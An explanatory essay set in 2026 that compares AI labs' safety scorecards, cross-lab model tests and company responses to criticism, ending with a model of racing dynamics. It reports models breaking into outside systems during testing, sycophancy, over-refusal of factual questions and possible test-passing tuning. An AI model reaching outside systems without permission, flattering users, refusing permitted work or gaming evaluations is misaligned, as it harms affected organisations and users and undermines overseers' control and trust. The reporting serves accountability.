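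The two previous editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* used nearly the same method, with six reviewers in July 2025 and eight in December 2025.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
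| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

Small differences in this table mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and one passage of the 2026 edition still lists it with a C+. Anthropic is 0.04 points short of a B-. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved, although the company never published a safety framework. Only four reviewers served on all three panels, so changes in membership may explain some of that movement. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is more reliable, since it appears in all three editions.

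xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh has clearer causes. Between the last two editions, its grade dropped from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and they saw no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. But xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time, and answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. A small part of the fall may therefore reflect how xAI treated the institute.

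### What the grades reward

A company can raise its grade by publishing more. xAI's grade for risk assessment rose from F to D between the two 2025 editions, after it began publishing model cards. The company may have started testing more, or may only have started reporting its tests. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume company reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well labs protect their model weights, because the labs rarely publish enough about it.

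The grades also reflect the institute's opinions. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. A lab that opposes the ban gets less credit, even if it tests its models carefully.

Some of the reviewers have taken sides too. Stuart Russell testified as Musk's paid expert against OpenAI shortly before the 2026 grading. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin attacked Anthropic's draft bill. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and OpenAI came second even with Russell on the panel. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any reviewer graded one company unusually harshly.

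Readers who think extinction is unlikely may object to counting the existential safety domain, where six of the nine companies got an F and none did better than a D+. Averaging only the other five letter grades from 2026 raises Anthropic's grade to about 2.8, a B-, but leaves the top four and bottom three companies in the same order.

The institute conceded in its first 2025 edition that its method may disadvantage Chinese companies. The method rewards voluntary promises and openness, which are less common in China, where companies already have to follow rules on generative AI. The 2026 edition gave reviewers a summary of those rules, and DeepSeek still failed.

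### A weaker promise and a better grade

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C in summer 2025 to a C+ that winter and a B- in summer 2026. The second rise came in the first edition after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the change that the MisAnthropic signatories complained about.

The reviewers had noticed the change. One wrote that "Anthropic’s retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended reversing it. But the pause commitment is only part of this domain, which also covers how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds, chooses safeguards and assigns responsibility. The reviewers thought Anthropic's document was the most detailed of all. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards in the new version.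 The new version also added regular reports on overall risk and a list of safety goals.

The RSP became more informative but less binding, and a B- is a reasonable grade for the whole document. The grade alone doesn't show that the RSP became less binding, which is the change that matters most to Anthropic's critics.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. According to the institute, OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled its earlier pause commitments.

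### How Tegmark can rank Anthropic first and call it unsafe

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". His institute had ranked Anthropic first in three editions in a row. The two judgments are consistent because a company can rank above its rivals and still be unsafe by an absolute standard, which is probably the standard most of the safety campaigners who signed had in mind.

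The grades are consistent with both. A C+ is a mediocre mark, and in existential safety, the domain closest to Tegmark's concerns, Anthropic got a D+. Several reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving AI and might permanently lose control of it, which is close to the first charge in the statement. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Tegmark had also criticised the whole industry when the winter 2025 grades came out, telling Fortune (2025) that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely and blaming a lack of regulation.

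The index grades precautions and doesn't estimate the total danger a lab poses. He would contradict it if he said that Anthropic was more dangerous than xAI because Anthropic's safety practices were worse. But he could think Anthropic more dangerous for another reason, such as being closer to superintelligence, since a careful lab with a very powerful model may pose a larger risk than a careless lab with a weak one.

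Tegmark signed a statement about the company with the best grade and not the one with the worst, and it is fair to ask why. The organisers answer that Anthropic trades on its reputation for safety, which is a complaint about advertising. The index offers some support for this complaint, as one reviewer criticised companies for "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they differed only marginally on the largest risks.

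### The White House promises, scored

It is easier to score whether a company has kept its promises than how safe it is in general, because the scorer can start from the wording of the promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on the eight commitments of 2023, which 16 companies had accepted by July 2024.

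The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The first commitment, on red-teaming, became three indicators: whether a company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside testers and whether the tests cover all the listed risks. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

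The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%, although it signed only in 2024. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had not made these promises, so they have no score.

The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, with 11 of the 16 getting no points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and the other two companies that scored can have earned only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

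A company that scored zero on this scale published no evidence of keeping its promise, but it may still have kept it. Only the sixth commitment required public reports, and a lab has good reason not to publish how it protects its model weights, since thieves could use that information. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, partly because the half that made no models producing either still earned points. The other eight averaged 84%.

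OpenAI failed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, which is relevant to Jan Leike's complaint that the company neglected its safety team. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed, so Anthropic failed too. The result is consistent with Leike's account, but it doesn't show that OpenAI treated its team worse than Anthropic did.

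### Frameworks and openness

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates how AI companies manage risk by looking only at their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 such frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "may consider".

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%, and every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. These scores support David Robinson and Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that AI labs neglect established safety engineering methods, but only in what the labs put in writing, because Stelling and colleagues did not examine what happens inside the companies.

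G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%. Its co-founder, Aidan Gomez, later objected to letting the leading labs write the industry's rules. He may be right, but his company has promised less than any of the other 11.

The study also adds to the case against xAI. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Removing a limit that a model has already passed looks bad, although a draft is not a commitment. The study scored Anthropic's RSP as it stood before February 2026, so that score can't help settle the argument about the weaker pause commitment.

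Another scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies out of 100 only on what they disclose. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The large labs that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, finished in the middle.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that xAI and Midjourney published nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks. For xAI, this covers an earlier period than its recent model cards do, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the scored model as Grok 3, which came before Grok 4. The same page shows that IBM, OpenAI, Google, Meta and three other companies supplied their own reports. The researchers had to compile the reports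 for Anthropic, xAI and four others, and may have missed things that the companies could have pointed out.

Openness also depends on who a company's customers are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling only to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may ask for this information, which would explain IBM's score of 95. But IBM scored only 53% on the White House promises, so a company that scores well on openness may not score well on other measures.

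The four scorecards broadly agree about the leading labs. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in three of them, and xAI does badly wherever it appears. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the White House study and the transparency index. All the scorers also rely heavily on the same company documents.

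### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

A model can behave badly even if its maker has published an excellent safety framework, so some charges can only be checked by testing the model. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and misuse, and they published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab used its own tests and relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could examine the model itself. All six models were already public, so the tests came too late to prevent a release.

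Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were, on the whole, as well aligned as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated too readily with simulated users who wanted help causing harm. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't have.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful. OpenAI's own models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

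Both labs publicly praised a competitor's product, which makes the findings more credible than their usual remarks about each other. Neither report supports the idea that one company is careful and the other reckless. In the following months, their leaders accused each other of "doublespeak" and "safety theater". Testing a model could not confirm these charges because they are about motives.

However, each lab chose the tests, and both companies have since released much more capable models, so the findings are a poor guide to the systems that caused trouble in 2026.

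### When models reached outside systems

In several incidents in 2026, described below, a model reached someone else's system without permission during testing or training. These incidents showed how well labs contained their models in practice.

| When it happened | Lab | Who disclosed it, and when | Delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest case | Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. |
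| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July | Three days | A swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| Summer | OpenAI | OpenAI, September | Up to a few months | Agents probed US government websites. |
| 20 September | OpenAI | OpenAI, by 25 September | Five days at most | An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. |

Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure, and the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's two in September. The table leaves out the two other cases in the nonprofits' complaint that involve Anthropic's models, and most of the losses of control that California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted.

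Google and Meta are not in the table, but this doesn't show that they contain their models better. A lab that watches its agents less closely, or publishes less about them, would also appear to have fewer incidents.

The delays are hard to compare as well. Hugging Face itself announced the July attack, and OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its own cases, but much later. The delay alone doesn't show whether poor monitoring kept Anthropic from discovering the April break-in until July, or whether it knew in April and was slow to tell people.

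The AI Safety Index also can't account for incidents that haven't been disclosed. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on 3 June. Anthropic's first break-in had already happened, but nobody had disclosed it, so the reviewers couldn't take it into account. They might have graded Anthropic lower if they had known.

The reviewers did warn about the right problem, that models can be dangerous before their release. Accusers who focused on system cards for public models had mostly overlooked it. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended assessing the risks before such use. Axios covered this edition on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The attack came during a test and not during ordinary internal use, so the recommendation might not have prevented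 it.

Ranking labs by known incidents alone would put OpenAI and Anthropic last, nearly reversing the order in the index. Both build some of the most capable agents and test them heavily for hacking ability, which creates more opportunities for an escape. They also publish more about what goes wrong. An incident count therefore reflects these factors as well as carelessness.

### Where the charges fit, and where they don't

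The table below sets three of the scores beside the charges that come up most often in the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

| Lab | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | White House promises | SaferAI | Most common charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 80% | 34% | Weakened promises, bad faith |
| OpenAI | C | 83% | 33% | Poor safety culture, weak containment, bad faith |
| Google DeepMind | C | 77% (Google) | 20% | Late or missing reports |
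| Meta | D+ | 67% | 21% | Harm to children |
| Z.ai | D- | – | – | Few |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | – | – | Few |
| xAI | F | – | 16% | Missing reports, weak safeguards |
| DeepSeek | F | – | – | Weak safeguards |
| Mistral | F | – | – | Few |

The charges often match the evidence. Researchers at rival labs complained that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, and xAI scores badly on almost every measure of disclosure and risk management. SaferAI gave it 5% for the safeguards in its framework. DeepSeek's failing grade is consistent with the government tests that found its models easy to misuse. The index also supports part of the charge against Meta, since reviewers criticised its record on children's safety.

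The charge that OpenAI has a poor safety culture is harder to compare with a score. The Future of Life Institute says its method may undervalue culture because culture is hard to measure. The closest evidence in the index concerns whistleblowing. OpenAI is one of only two companies to have published a whistleblowing policy, but months before it fired the three safety researchers, reviewers thought its treatment of employees did not always match the policy. The attack on Hugging Face supports the separate charge of weak containment, which also applies to Anthropic.

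A company can face many charges and still score well on safety. OpenAI faces lawsuits from 11 states and criticism from a long list of former employees, yet it has the second-highest grade in the index and the highest score on the White House promises. Its size partly explains this. More people use ChatGPT, so its failures can hurt more people, and a large company has more former employees and more money to pay damages. Some of the charges also concern events that the scorers had not yet seen.

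Mistral shows the opposite pattern. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and so promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to the institute, Mistral still had none in June 2026. This is one of the clearest broken promises in the industry, and anyone can check it, but it has attracted much less criticism than Anthropic's revised RSP. Meanwhile, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was accusing his American competitors of negligence. Z.ai, which signed under its old name, Zhipu, has not published a framework either.

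Accusers may ignore Mistral because its models are less capable, which is a fair reason to worry about it less. They also gain less by attacking it, since a rival wins few customers by criticising a small competitor, and an American attorney general has little reason to sue a French company with few users in the state. Critics can't easily call Mistral a hypocrite either, because it has never built its brand on caution. Anthropic, which has built its brand that way, gets most of the blame for a retreat from pause commitments that reviewers also found at three other labs.

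Nine companies are too few to test these explanations. A correlation between their ranking by number of accusations and their ranking on the index would have to reach about 0.7, on a scale from -1 to 1, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nobody seems to have carefully counted the accusations, and anyone who did would have to decide whether eight nearly identical lawsuits are one charge or eight. Size, capability and openness also tend to go together among these labs, so even a strong correlation could not show which of them attracts accusers.

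The scores also don't measure how likely each lab is to cause a disaster. The grades can't yet be checked against a record of AI catastrophes, the way airlines' safety ratings can be checked against their crashes, so nobody knows how much safer a lab with a C+ is than a lab with an F.

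## What accusations change in company conduct and policy

Whether an accusation is fair and accurate does not determine whether it makes a lab safer. Accusers can get too much credit when a lab changes something soon after a complaint, because the lab may have planned the change already or may be responding to a lawsuit, a new law or an accident. To judge whether the complaint caused the change, it helps to know what the lab intended beforehand, what reason it gave for changing, and what other pressures it faced at the time.

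Accusations could also lead labs to copy whichever rival looks most careful, or to cite their rivals' carelessness as a reason to relax their own rules.

### Corrections and refusals

In each of these cases a lab faced a specific criticism and either changed something or defended what it had done.

| Criticism | What the lab did | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tied exit agreements to vested pay (May 2024) | Removed the clauses that month | Staff should feel comfortable raising concerns |
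| OpenAI did not give its safety team the promised computing power (May 2024) | Restated a version of the promise in August 2024 | – |
| OpenAI's restructuring would end its nonprofit's control (until May 2025) | Kept the nonprofit in control, May 2025 | Talks with civic leaders and two attorneys general |
| Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without fully defining its next safety level (May 2025) | Kept its policy | The 2023 promise was outdated |
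| OpenAI's Pentagon contract was weak on surveillance (February 2026) | Tightened the wording, 2 March 2026 | To make its principles as clear as possible |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards (February 2026) | Defended the release | The framework's wording was ambiguous |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause (February 2026) | Defended the change | Pausing alone would do little to reduce the overall risk |
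| Anthropic's draft bill overrode state laws (October 2026) | Promised new wording | To match its earlier proposals better |

OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements is the clearest case of a company correcting a policy in response to accusations, because the criticism explains it better than anything else that happened the same month. Altman said in August 2024 that the company wanted staff to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

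At the same time he reaffirmed that OpenAI would dedicate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures. Jan Leike had said the company broke a slightly different promise, which was made to his own team, and that team no longer existed. "Safety measures" could include the ordinary filters on ChatGPT. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept either promise.

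The effect of accusations on OpenAI's restructuring is harder to isolate because several pressures came at once. The company had planned to remove its nonprofit's control over the business, and former employees and outside experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, objected. Mediafax's *Din nou, îngrijorări față de reorganizarea OpenAI*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters report, says that such criticism, including Musk's lawsuit, forced OpenAI to change its plan. OpenAI attributed the change to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states and could have challenged the plan in court. The critics had written to the same two officials, so both explanations may be right. The new plan did not satisfy the critics, because the business would no longer have to put its mission ahead of its investors.

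The leaked draft bill is unusually good evidence of a change because it shows what Anthropic was asking for before the criticism. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. On 30 November Amodei went further, writing that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to exceed it in most areas.

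Amodei also moved towards his critics on two other points. Charlie Bullock had objected that the draft did not require auditors to hold a government licence, and Amodei now proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties should test models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Erick Erickson had pointed out that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability, and Amodei now wrote that obeying AI law should not protect a company from being sued. An essay commits Anthropic to less than a redrafted bill would, and Cimino had said that the October draft left out some ideas because they were too new. Still, the match on all three points suggests that Amodei had noticed the complaints.

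Anthropic was less accommodating in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of dropping that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its policy did define the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. It also corrected its article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy. Anthropic explained its position better after the criticism but did not restore the promise.

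xAI's behaviour is the most difficult to interpret. It published a system card for Grok 4 six weeks after researchers at rival labs complained that there wasn't one. But it published its overdue safety framework in the same month, so it may have been catching up on its paperwork anyway. After Grok Code Fast 1 failed xAI's own limit of 50% on a test of lying, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, according to Gallagher. xAI may have made the model more honest because of the criticism, or it may have worked on it just long enough to pass.

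### Matching a rival's promise

Amodei's "race to the top" is a theory about how good practice spreads, and his November essay explained one way it is supposed to work. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that once a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

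This is a polite way of organising accusations against rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some recruits cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which gives the other company a false impression of what recruits want. That impression could still make a lab safer, but the evidence for the theory is Amodei's recollection, and he has a strong incentive to remember the successes.

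A pledge Amodei made in September 2026 allows a better test because it is dated and documented. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Thomas reported that Altman and Musk endorsed the call within hours, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

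Coxon may have hastened the essay, but he can't have given Amodei the idea of slowing down, because Amodei had already signed the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four on 16 November. The terms in the table come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all study the safety of AI models.

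| Evaluator | What it gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which employees they can talk to and can withhold material to protect trade secrets |
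| METR at OpenAI | Records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour that METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Access to the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

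OpenAI made the same promise as Anthropic within hours, but by December its terms still fell short of Anthropic's. Altman had promised employee-like access, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's assessors can't read its internal Slack messages, and that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. He is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. Mother Jones is harsher, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

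OpenAI also may not have been imitating Anthropic. Its announcement of the assessments cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* read this too strongly, as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act.

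Mikita Balesni, one of the fired researchers, says he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over access in the week he left, about six weeks before the announcement. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on the day of the announcement, therefore can't have started the process. Balesni says he asked colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating at all, since Altman had already promised the access, and nobody had a good answer.

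OpenAI had begun giving outside researchers access before Altman's pledge. After the attack on Hugging Face, it let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit work on site, at first for two days and eventually for six. Four months is a large improvement on six days. The attack, the pledge and the accord could each have contributed to that improvement, but the public record doesn't show how much each did.

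Anthropic's terms for reviewers seem to have improved under pressure. Days before Anthropic announced them, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR published a proposal that asked for private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings and that METR could publicly question any redaction. The two sides must have agreed on most of this earlier, so METR's proposal can't have produced the terms in a day, but the prospect of publicity may have helped.

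Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to see material it can't publish, either because it would help criminals or because it is commercially sensitive.

Readers still have to take much of the first result on trust. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a developer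 that fears a race, but withholding the information also helps a company compete. METR did list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

### What Amodei asked for and what he did

In September, on the day of the first essay, Representative Ro Khanna had said that Amodei's plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" and demanded a ban on self-improving AI, along with civil and criminal liability. Representative Ted Lieu praised the plan for outside evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

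In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out five rules for a federal law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) described:

- Labs would assess a powerful model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it.
- Every lab would admit evaluators with employee-like access.
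- A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- A lab could not go beyond certain levels of capability until its safeguards had caught up.

Anthropic had started on some of this itself, but its waiting period is much shorter. According to InfoCom, it plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on future ones. Amodei published both numbers, and the difference fits his argument that a lab can be more cautious if its rivals must be equally cautious, though a critic could call it hypocritical.

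Anthropic's costlier step was to delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next advanced model from November to January. Amodei said that the delay, of at least six weeks, would allow better security for the model weights and better alignment, and that no security incident had caused it. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow. The stated reasons for the delay did not include accusations. My guess is that the criticism that autumn may have made the delay easier to defend to investors.

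The new proposals did not win over people who want a ban. Representative Greg Casar answered that "Blog posts are nice" but "Laws are better", and promoted his bill with Senator Sanders to outlaw superintelligence. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would discover that. He supports the proposed risk reports but doubts they would constrain a lab that wanted to game them.

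### When a rival's failings become an excuse

Comparison with rivals can give a lab grounds to relax its safety practices as well as pressure to improve them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

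Other labs have written similar clauses. In the February 2025 revision of its framework, Google said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, and promised in that case to press the American government to act. Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay only if it has a significant lead.

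These clauses have some logic, since a filter on one lab's model prevents less harm if someone can already get dangerous help from another lab's model. But the lab that wants to relax its rules also decides whether its rival's safeguards are good enough. Under such a clause, an accusation against a rival can serve both as advertising and as evidence for changing a safety policy. Boaz Barak's complaint about Grok 4, made while he worked at OpenAI, is the kind of claim that OpenAI would have to establish before using its clause. This is another reason for outsiders to check such accusations.

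Competition can also affect a lab's judgment, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original RSP. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could require a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His account is valuable because he was inside the company, but he was also defending its decision to loosen the policy.

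It is less clear that distrust of rivals caused the loosening. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. A lab that trusted its competitors would face the same pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the change by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead", which refers to their speed rather than their morals. Murgia gives distrust a larger role, arguing that each company believes it should build powerful AI because its rival is flawed. Promises would loosen under either explanation, so the changes alone can't show which is right.

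### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013, gives a simple account of how hostility could reduce safety. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In the case where two teams know each other's abilities, each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. The leader's ability exceeds the follower's by a lead *L*.

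Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the other team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, so winning is worth about *s* − *L* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore overtake if

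s − L > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > L ÷ e

The leader can set its safety level as high as *L*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. It won't choose a lower level, because that would add danger and gain nothing. If *L*/*e* exceeds 1, the leader takes every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. Even a leader that bears the follower no ill will cuts its precautions, because of what the follower would do to stop it from winning.

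The paper takes enmity, *e*, as given. Saying that accusations increase it adds an assumption, and the reverse is just as plausible, since people who already dislike a rival will accuse it more. The accusation also has to match what *e* measures. Sutskever's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" fits well, because a dictator's victory would be bad even if the technology worked safely. A charge of carelessness doesn't, because it is about whether the rival's AI would be safe.

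A small extension, which is not in the paper, covers that kind of charge. Suppose the follower believes the leader's precautions are only a fraction *b* as effective as they really are, and the leader knows this. Letting the leader win now seems to be worth *b* × *s*(1 − *e*), and the leader's highest sustainable safety level becomes

s = L ÷ (1 − b(1 − e))

With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, if the follower thinks the leader's precautions are half as good as they really are (*b* = 0.5), the leader's safety level falls to about 0.29. The chance of disaster is then about 71%, almost as high as if enmity had doubled. A false accusation could therefore make a careful leader less careful, if the follower believed it. The model leaves out the good that a true accusation could do, for example by bringing in a regulator or embarrassing a lab into doing more tests.

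The formula also shows why leads matter so much in this debate. At the higher enmity, doubling the lead to 0.4 brings the chance of disaster back to 50%. Amodei makes a similar argument for tighter controls on exports to China, which he says would preserve an American lead and give companies room to be careful. Real races are more complicated than the one in the formula, because labs release many models, can learn from each other's accidents, and can buy some kinds of safety without losing time.

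### Cooperation in spite of the quarrels

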